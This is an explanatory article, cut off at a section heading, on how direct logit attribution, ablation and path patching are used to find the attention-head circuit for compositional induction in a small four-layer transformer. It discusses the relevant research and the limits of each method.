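# How ablation, logit attribution and path patching locate the circuit for compositional induction in a small transformer

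## The task, the model and the parts of a transformer

Compositional induction is the ability to infer a rule from examples in a prompt and apply it to a new combination of known symbols. For example, someone who has learned from examples that a nonsense word means swapping the words on either side of it can apply that rule to any other pair. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, can learn a limited form of this ability in training. To find which parts of a transformer produce it, researchers use mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps a person can follow.

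Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, took up that question for a transformer with only four layers. Their article revises a 2025 preprint by the same three authors, *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*. They combined three methods to find the relevant components. Direct logit attribution splits an output word's score into the amounts that individual components add to it. Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that lacks the information under study. Path patching changes only what one component passes to another. All three methods are hard to follow without some knowledge of the task and of how a transformer works inside.

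### One episode, worked by hand

The network receives prompts like this one, from the journal version:

`A S B | A=red | B=blue | D=pink | B S D=pink blue pink`

The correct output is `blue red blue`. A prompt together with its correct output makes up an episode.

The question is A S B, the part before the first bar, and everything after that bar is the support set. Three entries of the support set define primitives, which are symbols that each stand for one colour. The last entry defines a function, S, which turns its two arguments into a sequence of colours. The symbols B S D are the left-hand side (LHS) of this definition, and the colours pink blue pink are the right-hand side (RHS).

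Solving the episode starts from the RHS. Its first colour is pink, which belongs to D, and D stands third on the LHS. The next colour is blue, which belongs to B, and B stands first. The last colour is pink again, so it also comes from the third position. S therefore means the positions "third, first, third". In the question, the third symbol is B, which is blue, and the first is A, which is red, so the answer is blue red blue.

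In symbols, let $q = (q_1, q_2, q_3)$ be the question, $c$ the mapping from primitives to colours, and $\sigma$ the sequence of places that defines the function, here $\sigma = (3, 1, 3)$. The $i$-th colour of the answer is

$$y_i = c(q_{\sigma_i}).$$

The prompt states $c$, but a solver must recover $\sigma$ by applying the colour mapping in reverse to the example, which works only if the example's two arguments have different colours. The preprint's pseudocode follows the same logic. It builds a dictionary from symbols to colours and its reverse, turns the function's output into a list of places, then loops over that list and looks up the question's symbols.

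Two shortcuts fail on this episode. Copying the RHS gives pink blue pink. Replacing pink with red, because the question has A where the example has D, gives red blue red. The second shortcut fails because B comes first in the example but third in the question. To get the episode right, a procedure has to tie the output to places rather than to particular symbols.

### The rules of the task and what "held out" means

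Tang and colleagues generated their episodes at random from six colours and nine symbols. Any symbol can be a primitive or a function, and the roles change between episodes, so A may mean red in one episode and be a function in another. Each episode has three or four colour assignments and two to four function definitions (the example above shows only one definition). A function takes either one argument, written before it, or two, written on either side, so the function symbol always comes second. To create a definition, the generator draws a length between 2 and 5, randomly picks an argument for each position and translates the picks into colours.

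The training set has 10,000 episodes and the test set has 2,000. The test episodes are "held out", and the workable reading of this is in the main text, where single primitives and functions may recur but no test episode repeats a whole combination from training. According to the appendix, the primitive and function assignments in the test episodes do not overlap with those in the training set. This cannot be true of individual assignments, because nine symbols and six colours allow only 54 of the kind A=red, and the training set contains at least 30,000, counting repeats.

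The functions also recur in form. If we ignore the names of the symbols, a two-argument function with an output of 2 to 5 colours can take at most $2^2 + 2^3 + 2^4 + 2^5 = 60$ forms, and a one-argument function only 4. Training includes at least 20,000 definitions, so the network has almost certainly seen every form in the test set many times. In a test episode, only the assignment of colours to symbols and forms to function symbols is new. The network can get these assignments only from the prompt, so memorised answers don't help, but the task still demands much less than inferring an unfamiliar kind of rule.

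On the test episodes, the model reached 98% accuracy in the preprint and 94% in the journal version. Both versions describe the same layers, training settings and numbers of episodes, and nothing in either description explains the drop. The preprint describes outputs of "up to" five colours and the journal version outputs of two to five, but this may only be a difference in wording. The journal figure is the one to use. Performance fell to chance when Tang and colleagues moved the function symbol to the front, writing S A B instead of A S B, which shows that the skill is specialised to the original format.

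### Where the task comes from

The task comes from an old argument in cognitive science. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that neural networks do not explain systematicity, the fact that a person who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (Lake, 2019) tried to teach networks this skill by training them on a series of small translation problems, so that they would learn how to solve new ones. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) extended this approach with a standard transformer and called it meta-learning for compositionality. In this version, each episode has its own random grammar, in which nonsense words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. The network receives the study examples and the query as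 one long input. Its weights stay frozen at test time, so it has to work out a new grammar in a single pass over the prompt.

Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 study instructions and 10 queries of this kind. The participants produced exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time. The most systematic of the trained networks answered every query correctly when it gave its best response. Tang and colleagues kept the format but used simpler questions, which apply one function to primitives, whereas Lake and Baroni's queries can combine several.

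Later assessments of the 2023 result disagree. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested a network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept its test grammar and study examples and gave it 100 random queries, each with every possible pairing of words and colours. The network got 51 of the queries right under all pairings and 25 under none. On one query that it sometimes got right, accuracy was 62% when green was the colour that the study examples had shown only in isolation, and 16% when it was yellow. Output length also mattered. Training had included functions with outputs of 2 to 8 colours, and the network could not learn from examples to repeat something once or nine times. After retraining without functions of length 4, it could not reliably repeat something four times, although it had seen shorter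 and longer functions.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, compared Lake and Baroni's training and validation episodes after removing the names of words and colours. Of 200 validation episodes, 179 used a combination of functions that also occurred in the 100,000 training episodes. This is the same problem with the term "held out" as in the count of 60 forms above. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* gives a more favourable assessment. Its experiments indicate that this kind of training can teach a network to learn from the prompt in a way that reproduces human compositional behaviour.

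The dispute is mostly about whether such networks match or explain human systematicity. Searching for the responsible components only requires a network that solves most episodes of a fixed kind. But the critics' findings are relevant to how widely a mechanism found this way could generalize. Goodale and Mascarenhas's failure rates do not apply to Tang and colleagues' model, because they tested a different network on a harder task. Still, their result on missing lengths is a reason to expect that the mechanism training produces will fit the distribution of functions in the training set, and so is the collapse on S A B.

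### The model

Tang and colleagues' transformer has a two-layer encoder, which processes the whole prompt at once, and a two-layer decoder, which writes the answer one colour at a time. Many language models have only a decoder.

An encoder layer consists of self-attention, through which positions in the prompt exchange information in both directions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small non-linear network that transforms each position separately. A decoder layer has a cross-attention block between these two. Its self-attention lets each position of the answer draw only on itself and earlier positions of the answer, while its cross-attention lets the answer's positions draw on the encoder's output. The decoder has no other access to the prompt, so any information the decoder needs about the question or the definition of S must be present, in usable form, at some position of the encoder's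 output.

Each attention block has eight attention heads, which move information between positions. This gives 16 heads in the encoder and 32 in the decoder, few enough to examine one by one.

Tokens are the units of text, and in this task each one is a symbol, a colour, a bar, an equals sign, or a marker for the start or end of a sequence. The decoder begins from a start marker, emits a colour, takes that colour as its next input and continues until it emits an end marker. Each token becomes a vector of 128 numbers, its embedding. Attention by itself ignores token order, so the model adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position, and the sum encodes both the token and its position. This model uses sinusoidal position vectors, which consist of sines and cosines of different frequencies. Moving one place along the sequence rotates the position vector, so a network can in principle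 compute with positions, a property that the walkthrough *Induction heads—illustrated* touches on.

Tang and colleagues trained the model for 50 passes over the 10,000 episodes in batches of 25, for a total of 20,000 weight updates. The loss was cross-entropy, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct next token. They used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate that rose to 0.001 during the first pass and then declined steadily to 0.00005. They also applied dropout of 0.1, which set a random tenth of the values to zero at each update.

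### The residual stream and the output scores

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed the description of transformers on which most work of this kind relies. At its centre is the residual stream. Each token position has one, and it is simply a running sum: the embedding, plus everything that the attention heads and MLPs have added at that position so far. If $x_0$ is the embedding with its position vector, then at the end of the layers

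$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m,$$

where $h$ and $m$ are the vectors that the individual heads and MLPs contribute. The stream does no processing of its own. A component reads from it through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back. Information stays in the sum until a later component cancels it.

Textbooks usually present this differently. They join the results of all heads in a block into one long vector and multiply it by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this equals running each head separately with its own slice of the matrix and adding up the results. Because of this equivalence, it makes sense to speak of what one head contributes, or to replace one head's output and leave the rest alone. Heads in the same block do not affect one another, but a head in a later layer computes its output non-linearly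 from a stream that includes the outputs of earlier heads.

At the top of the decoder, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into predictions. It has one column for each token in the vocabulary, and the inner product of the final vector with a column is that token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all. In the running episode, the decoder's first position should have a higher logit for blue than for red, pink or any other token.

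LayerNorm complicates this sum. It subtracts the mean of the 128 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Tang and colleagues' model applies it before each attention block and each MLP, and once more at the end of the encoder and of the decoder. Most of the operation is linear, and Elhage and colleagues set it aside because one can merge it into the neighbouring weights, up to a variable scaling. But that scaling depends on the whole vector, so changing one head's contribution changes the scaling of every head's contribution.

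The MLPs also complicate the analysis. Elhage and colleagues studied models without MLPs because they had had much less success in understanding them, and they called this a major weakness of their work. Tang and colleagues' model has MLPs, but they analyze only the attention heads. They justify this with earlier research on a different model, in which MLPs mattered less for tasks of this type. This is a reasonable way to start, but nobody has ruled out a contribution from this model's MLPs, which are a natural place for computations on information that heads have already brought to one position.

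### How an attention head works

Each head turns the vectors that it reads into queries, keys and values. A query expresses what a position looks for, a key what a position offers for matching, and a value what the head copies once a match has occurred. If the rows of $X_Q$, $X_K$ and $X_V$ are the vectors at the relevant positions,

$$Q = X_Q W_Q, \qquad K = X_K W_K, \qquad V = X_V W_V.$$

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. In cross-attention, the queries come from the decoder, and the keys and values come from the encoder. The weight matrices reduce the 128 numbers at each position in the residual stream to 16, so a single head works with only a small part of what the stream contains.

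The head then compares every query with every key:

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad d_{\text{head}} = 16.$$

Each row of $A$ belongs to one querying position and holds weights that add up to 1. Suppose that a position has scores of 4, 1 and 1 for three others. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. In the jargon, the position "attends to" the first of the three. The output of the head is

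$$Z = A \, X_V W_V W_O,$$

where $W_O$ expands the 16 numbers back to 128, ready for addition to the residual stream.

The weight matrices form two pairs. $W_Q W_K^\top$ is the QK circuit, which determines where the head takes information from, and $W_V W_O$ is the OV circuit, which determines what it writes after attending there. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, so a head can select a position by one property and copy a different one. In the running episode, a head could select the token at position 11 because it is marked as "third in the question" and copy from it the fact that it is blue.

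An earlier head's output can change a later head's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these three cases Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition, respectively. Q-composition and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what information it moves.

### From the induction head to compositional induction

The induction head is the best-known example of composition. When a text contains token A followed by B, and A later occurs again (A B … A), an induction head raises the score of B as the next token. It depends on another head in an earlier layer.

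The earlier one is a previous-token head. At each position it attends to the position before and writes that token's identity into the stream, so the position of B holds both B and the information "preceded by A". In the next layer, the induction head at the second A forms a query from A. The head's keys reflect the "preceded by" information, so the best match is the position of B. The OV circuit then copies the identity of B, which raises B's logit. One layer cannot do this, because without the previous-token head the key at B would contain only B and its position.

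Elhage and colleagues found that such heads continue repeated sequences even when the tokens are random, so the mechanism does not depend on which words usually go together. The version just described uses K-composition. *Induction heads—illustrated* also describes a version with Q-composition, in which heads move information about positions between tokens and use it to calculate where to attend. Q-composition induction heads seem to form less easily.

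An induction head alone cannot answer `A S B`. The string occurs only once in the prompt, so there is no earlier continuation to copy, and the answer, blue red blue, does not occur in the prompt. Something like induction could retrieve a single colour from A=red, but not the order in which to retrieve the colours, because the only evidence about order involves another pair of arguments. The network has to take the order from one place in the prompt and the colours from another.

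Counting tokens from the start of the prompt, the question's symbols A and B are at positions 1 and 3. Every prompt opens with the question, so absolute position is enough to tell first from third. The definition of S starts at position 17 here but could start elsewhere in another episode, so D's absolute position, 19, doesn't show its place in the definition. The model has to compare it with the position of S, 18, to determine that D comes just after the function symbol and is therefore third. This information then has to reach the pink at position 21, the first colour on the RHS. The blue at position 11 also has to receive the information that its symbol, B, comes third in the question.

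According to Tang and colleagues, separate groups of heads prepare these two pieces of information, and a head in the decoder's last layer matches them. Its query at the start marker and its key at the blue token both encode "third". An ordinary induction head matches a token with an earlier copy of itself. Here the query and key share only a place, and the head can then copy any of the six colours.

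## Direct logit attribution and the head that writes the answer

Tang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output, so they first had to find the head that writes the answer. Direct logit attribution (DLA) measures how much each component adds directly to a token's logit, excluding any effect it has through later components.

### From the logit lens to a score for each component

Direct logit attribution developed from the logit lens, which a blog post about GPT models introduced in 2020. As the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the lens applies the model's final unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. This shows at what depth the right answer becomes visible, but not which component produced it, because the stream mixes the outputs of everything before that point. Direct logit attribution applies the same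 unembedding to the output of one component at a time.

Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the vectors that add up to the final residual stream at one position of the decoder. For the final LayerNorm, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation, $\gamma$ the learned scale and $\beta$ the learned shift. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so one can subtract the mean from each component separately. If $\tilde c_j$ is $c_j$ minus its own mean, and $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry, then

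$$\text{LN}(x_{\text{final}}) = \frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_j \gamma \odot \tilde c_j + \beta.$$

Now hold $\sigma$ at the value it had when the model processed this prompt. The logit of a token $t$ with unembedding vector $u_t$ becomes a sum with one term for each component, plus a constant:

$$\ell_t = \sum_j a_j(t) + u_t \cdot \beta, \qquad a_j(t) = \frac{u_t \cdot (\gamma \odot \tilde c_j)}{\sigma}.$$

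The number $a_j(t)$ is the direct contribution of component $j$ to token $t$. It is positive when the rescaled output points in the direction of $u_t$ and negative when it points away.

This sum describes a single run exactly, up to rounding. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) applied the same accounting to language models with three to four billion parameters, and the contributions of all heads and MLPs summed to within 0.05 nats of the model's logit (nats are the natural-logarithm units in which logits are measured). The fixed $\sigma$ is a problem only when someone reads $a_j(t)$ as the effect of removing component $j$.

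Each head's contribution can also be split by source position, because a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does this. In the running episode, this would show separately what a head copies from the blue at position 11 and what it copies from the blue at position 22.

Direct logit attribution requires a residual stream that LayerNorm does not change until the end. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, points out that this holds for transformers that apply LayerNorm before each block. If LayerNorm comes after each block instead, it changes the stream at every layer, so one can no longer apply only the final normalization to an early output. Tang and colleagues' model applies LayerNorm before each block.

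### Three heads and two colours

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, only three heads write to it, and normalization has already been applied. The correct colour is blue. The rival is pink, which a head would promote if it just copied the right-hand side of the definition. Let the unembedding vectors be $u_{\text{blue}} = (2, 1)$ and $u_{\text{pink}} = (2, -1)$, so that the first dimension contributes equally to both logits and the second separates them.

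| Head | Output | Adds to blue | Adds to pink | Blue minus pink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Sum | (4, 1.5) | 9.5 | 6.5 | 3 |

Head 2 makes the model choose blue, the correct answer, over pink. Head 1 contributes the largest share of the blue logit, 63%, but it raises the pink logit by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Head 3 adds 1.5 to the blue logit but more to the pink logit, which makes the correct answer less likely.

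The logit difference is more informative because softmax depends only on differences between logits. Adding 6 to both colours' logits doesn't change their probabilities. If blue's logit is 3 higher, its probability is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 95%, whatever the individual logits are.

A logit difference compares only two tokens, so it can miss competition from others. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used it to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The logit of the right name exceeded that of the other name by 3.56 on average, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. But its mean probability was only 49%, because much of the rest went to words that were neither name. In the colour task, blue competes with five other colours and the end marker, so comparing it with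 one other token may not be enough. One alternative, used in *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), is to compare the token with the average of the vocabulary by subtracting the mean unembedding vector from the token's own.

### Dec-cross-1.5, the Output Head

Tang and colleagues computed how much each decoder head contributes to the logit of the correct token, adjusting for the decoder's final LayerNorm. The largest contribution came from Dec-cross-1.5, which they named the Output Head. They count layers and heads from 0, so this is the sixth cross-attention head in the decoder's second and last layer.

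Their scores measure contributions to the correct token's logit rather than to a logit difference, so they have the same weakness as the "Adds to blue" column above. A head that raised the logits of all six colours relative to the end marker could also rank high. The journal version specifies that the scores are fractions of the total logits, which the preprint's caption omits. Such fractions are hard to interpret when some contributions are positive and others negative. In the eighteen models that Oskin examined, the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. A prediction in those models depends on thousands of small units (single MLP units or single channels of a head) if they are counted by absolute size, but on dozens if they are counted by their share of the net contribution.

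Fortunately, the case for Dec-cross-1.5 doesn't depend on the scores alone. Tang and colleagues also looked at where the head attends. For the first three output tokens, the position with the most attention held the token that the model wrote next in more than 90% of cases, across all test episodes. In the running episode, this means that the start marker attends mainly to a blue token in the prompt. The measure compares attention with what the model actually wrote, not with the right answer, so it tests whether the head's attention predicts the output. After the third token the match is weaker, and two other heads in the same block, Dec-cross-1.1 and Dec-cross-1.3, partly compensate. (Whether heads take over when another one is removed is a separate question, which requires ablation.)

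A head that attends strongly to blue could still copy something else from that position, so Tang and colleagues examined the head's OV circuit. They multiplied the representation of a colour, such as red, by $W_V W_O$ to get the vector the head would write if it attended only to that token. They then took the inner product of this vector with the unembedding vector of the same colour. The inner product was large compared with a null distribution built from randomly sampled unembedding vectors.

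This check provides some of the comparison that the single logit lacks. If the head raised every colour equally, red's vector would score no higher than another colour's. The check is more demanding when the random sample includes more colours, because a bar or an end marker is not a plausible alternative to red.

Wang and colleagues had run similar tests on three GPT-2 heads that copy names into the output. They computed what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a name, and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. This was true for more than 95% of names, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found two heads that attend to names in much the same way but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the score of the name they attend to. The OV test is needed because an attention map can't distinguish these two kinds of head.

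There is therefore good evidence that Dec-cross-1.5 finds a colour and copies it to the output, but weaker evidence that it is the primary contributor, because the comparison, like the rest of the study, leaves out the MLPs. In other small transformers, MLPs account for most of the direct effect on the logits. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) split the output of 50 models trained on elliptic curves into the contributions of heads and MLPs. The MLP in layer 1 contributed 7.5 times as much as individual heads, and all heads together accounted for less than 15% of the variance in the logits. The proportions may well be different here, since that task has little in common with copying a colour from the prompt, but scoring the MLPs would have been an easy way to check.

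### Why the encoder's heads have no score

The sum behind a logit contains only vectors that components have added to the decoder's residual stream. The encoder's heads, 16 of the model's 48, affect the decoder only through cross-attention, so they do not appear in the sum. They have no attribution score, rather than a score of zero, and may still matter to the answer.

The method can be partly extended to the encoder. If we fix a cross-attention head's attention weights and the scale of the encoder's final LayerNorm, the head's output is linear in the encoder's output. The head's contribution to a logit then splits into the amounts that individual encoder components contribute through the values.

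This doesn't work for the keys, which affect the output through softmax by changing where the head attends. Suppose an encoder head marks the blue at position 11 as belonging to the third symbol of the question. The mark helps the Output Head find the right token, but it may not add anything to the logit of blue. The extended method could therefore give that encoder head a score near zero, even though the Output Head might attend to red without it.

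Heads in the decoder's first layer pose a similar problem. They do have a direct score, but it leaves out their influence on the Output Head's query. Tang and colleagues had to intervene in the model to find the heads that supply the query and the keys, so they used path patching.

### Where direct scores mislead

The fixed LayerNorm scale can make a direct score a poor guide to what happens when a component is gone. The exact direct effect of component $j$ on token $t$ is

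$$D_j(t) = u_t \cdot \left[\text{LN}(x_{\text{final}}) - \text{LN}(x_{\text{final}} - c_j)\right],$$

where the second LayerNorm computes a new $\sigma$ for the smaller sum. In the example with three heads, suppose for simplicity that the normalization always rescales the vector to the same length, 4.27, which is the length of (4, 1.5). Without head 1, only (1, 1.5) remains, with a length of 1.80. The normalization stretches it by a factor of 2.37, and the difference between blue and pink rises from 3 to 7.1, although head 1 had a difference score of 0. The example exaggerates the problem because head 1 makes up most of the stream.

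*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared direct logit attribution with the exact direct effect for every attention head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 text sequences. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). These figures are for the logit of the correct token, so they may not carry over to differences between logits.

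They then removed the cause by replacing $\sigma$ with a constant in one LayerNorm after another and training the model a little further so that it could adapt. For GPT-2 small this took 300 training steps and raised the loss on one of their test sets by 0.09 compared with the original model. The error of DLA in the resulting model is 0%, as the algebra requires, because removing $c_j$ changes the logit by exactly $a_j(t)$ when $\sigma$ is constant. A control model that kept its LayerNorms through the same amount of extra training had an error of 58%.

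This makes DLA exact for the altered model. Baroni and colleagues advise caution when using such a model in place of the original, because the two models' internals are similar but not identical. Even when DLA is exact, it measures only direct effects and leaves out indirect ones.

A wrong scale is a fairly mild problem when the goal is to pick out one head. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) argues that the rescaling is about the same for all heads at a given step, so it distorts the size of the scores but not their order. Two other errors are worse for heads in early layers. Later heads may amplify or cancel what an early head wrote, and an MLP may turn an output unrelated to the answer into one that favours it.

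*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) documents cancellation in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. The output of one first-layer head, L0H2, stayed almost unchanged in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote roughly its opposite and removed about 91% of it. To check that these heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues removed its output from the heads' value inputs. With that change, 91% of L0H2's output was still in the stream after the third layer's attention block, compared with 12% in a normal run.

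DLA gives L0H2 a large score in such cases and gives the erasing heads large scores of the opposite sign. The total is right, but the individual scores reveal little about what determines the prediction. Janiak and colleagues demonstrated this with four prompts. One ended in "either on the top or on the", and the model predicted "bottom". According to DLA, L0H2 favoured "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, its score hardly changed, so the head was writing much the same thing regardless of the prompt. The same replacement severely affected the scores of four other heads that DLA had ranked high.

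Dec-cross-1.5 is likely to avoid this problem because only one MLP and the final LayerNorm come after it. The heads of the decoder's first layer are more exposed, because both MLPs and all 16 heads of the second layer can cancel what they write. Janiak and colleagues recommend using prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant output averages out. They also recommend adding activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with one from another run and measures the full effect. The random episodes of the colour task meet the first recommendation, but a constant increase in all the colour logits would not average out if the score uses a single logit.

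### A ranking without a cut-off

Even accurate scores only rank components, so finding a circuit also requires deciding which components to include. Van Breda and Acar (2026) faced this problem in *Explaining the Explainer*, which studies a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding an equation that fits a set of data points. Like the model for the colour task, this transformer has an encoder and a decoder. They searched the encoder for the components responsible for operators such as sine.

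However, they use the name "direct logit attribution" for a different procedure. They replaced the output of one encoder component at a time, either with its average or with values from altered inputs, and recorded how much the operator's logit changed. This is ablation with a logit as the measure. It can score encoder components only because it includes indirect effects, and its results don't directly test the projection onto unembedding vectors.

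To build a circuit from the scores, van Breda and Acar started with all components replaced and restored them one by one, highest score first. For sine, restoring the first 50 components brought no improvement, and the model needed almost all components to perform acceptably. Their own patching method, an evolutionary search that tests whole combinations of components, found a working circuit for sine with 57 components, about half of the encoder. They note that any cut-off in the ranking is "inherently arbitrary" and that other thresholds could have produced circuits of very different sizes.

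They conclude that attribution mainly captures correlation, which is an odd description of a procedure that intervenes on the model. A more likely explanation is that measuring effects one component at a time doesn't reveal which components work together. If the model needs a chain of components, restoring only some of them has no effect. That would be a problem for any ranking of individual components, including one based on projections.

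Choosing a cutoff in a ranking of heads by direct contribution is harder when a model spreads the work across many heads. In the larger language models of Gao and Gao, which had to infer from examples which of two labels to give a sentence, no head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly. An answer with a margin of 1.3 nats therefore needs at least seven heads, and the ranking has no obvious cutoff. In the colour task one head stands out, so Tang and colleagues could start from it and trace its inputs without choosing a threshold. Their main analysis therefore left out Dec-cross-1.1 and Dec-cross-1.3, which do similar work on a smaller scale.

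## Ablation and what removing a head shows

Direct scores leave out everything that a head does through later components, and encoder heads have no direct score at all. Ablation covers both. The experimenter replaces a head's output with another vector, lets the rest of the model continue from there, and compares the result with an intact run. Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on prompt $x$, $M_h(x, a)$ its output when head $h$ writes $a$ instead of its usual vector, and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of error. The average effect of the ablation is then

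$$\Delta_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}(M_h(x, a)) - \mathcal{L}(M(x))\right].$$

When researchers "remove" a head, later components still receive some value in place of its output, and the effect of the removal can depend heavily on that value.

### What to put in a head's place

A hypothetical head writes two numbers at each colour in the prompt. The first is 1 if the colour's symbol comes first in the question and −1 if it comes third, and both cases are equally common. The second is always 5.

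| Ablation | Replacement | Removes | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | everything the head writes | nothing |
| Mean | (0, 5) | whatever varies across the averaged inputs | whatever they all share |
| Resample | (1, 5) or (−1, 5), from a random other input | the link between the output and the current prompt | the head's normal range of outputs |

Zero ablation is the simplest of these methods, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results in GPT-2 small. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a head's average output as if it were a constant. In the example, a large effect could come entirely from removing the 5.

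Mean ablation keeps the 5, but the researcher has to choose which inputs to average over. Wang and colleagues' task sentences, like the one about Mary and John, all mention one name twice. An average over such sentences would still contain the information that a name is repeated, which helps the model solve the task. They therefore averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, where no name is repeated and no single answer is right. They also computed a separate average for each sentence template to preserve grammatical information, because the word at a given position may be a subject in one template and a verb in another.

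Tang and colleagues mostly used mean ablation, but they don't specify which episodes and positions they averaged over. This could matter because the token at position 1 is always the question's first symbol, so an average taken separately at each position would preserve that information. They report qualitatively similar results with resampling, but resampling can't reveal this problem, because the output at position 1 in another episode also encodes that the symbol comes first. The problem shouldn't affect the colours in the support set, as long as the definitions come in random order.

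Resampling uses only values that the head really produces, but it needs many samples because a single replacement may be misleading. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 15 other prompts as sources. On average, this reduced the layer's direct contribution to the predicted token to about zero, but the individual replacements varied a lot.

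### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe two ways ablation can harm a model, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the current prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, or a combination that never occurred in training. If the head above should write 1 and resampling supplies −1, the model loses "first" and receives a false "third". Using the mean instead avoids the false "third", but the mean's first number is 0, a value the head never writes.

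Only deletion tells us how much the model needed the head's information. To isolate it as far as possible, Li and Janson use the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}(M_h(x, a), M(x))\right].$$

The loss here compares the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's, not with the correct answers. No zero, mean or resample ablation can do less damage than $a^*$, because the replacement each one uses doesn't depend on the current prompt. Its average loss is therefore an average of the losses from constant replacements, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. Any damage beyond that minimum must come from spoofing. No formula gives $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) uses the same procedure with up to 1,000 steps.

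"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" measures the damage from ablating each head and MLP in GPT-2 small on Wang and colleagues' indirect object identification task. For the median component, the damage from optimal ablation was 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 11.1% of that from zero ablation. By this account, about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation of a typical component comes from spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads later parts of the model.

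However, the optimal constant can contain anything that all the task's prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name is repeated, which Wang and colleagues took care to remove. If a head only signals this fact, optimal ablation supplies the same signal and the head looks unimportant. The method is good at measuring information that differs between prompts, but it can overlook a head that has the same necessary effect on all of them.

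The type of ablation also affects results for whole circuits, because researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. Li and Janson searched for circuits with 1,000 connections that reproduce GPT-2 small's behaviour on the name task. The best one under optimal ablation had a loss 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resampling. Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit also looked much better under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-built circuit's under optimal ablation, while under the other types even smaller circuits had losses 84% or 85% lower.

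*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored the same 26-head circuit on a scale where 1 is the whole model's performance and 0 is an empty circuit's. The circuit scored 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.906 with optimal ablation and 0.644 with resampling. But on prompts that the model got wrong, the circuit gave the same wrong answer most often with resampling (40.6% of cases), followed by mean ablation (15.2%) and optimal ablation (10.0%). Results were even more sensitive to the type of ablation in a smaller transformer that predicts argument names in Python documentation, where an eight-head circuit matched 77.1% of the model's correct answers with mean ablation but only 47.2% with resampling. A circuit's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which type of ablation was used.

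Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to put the different types on one scale. Take two prompts with opposite answers, on which a component has the values $a$ and $a'$, and let $m$ be the midpoint between them. Replacing $a$ with $v$ then amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{(a - a')/2}.$$

A dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two answers, and −1 inserts the value for the opposite answer. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 for true statements and 1 for false ones, so the midpoint is 3 and each value is 2 away from it. Setting the neuron to zero on a true statement gives $\lambda = (0-3)/2 = -1.5$, which pushes the model towards "false" harder than swapping in the value from a false statement would. Replacing the value with a dataset average of 2.5 gives −0.25, which is much closer to the 0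 that removes the difference.

### Keeping one head or removing one

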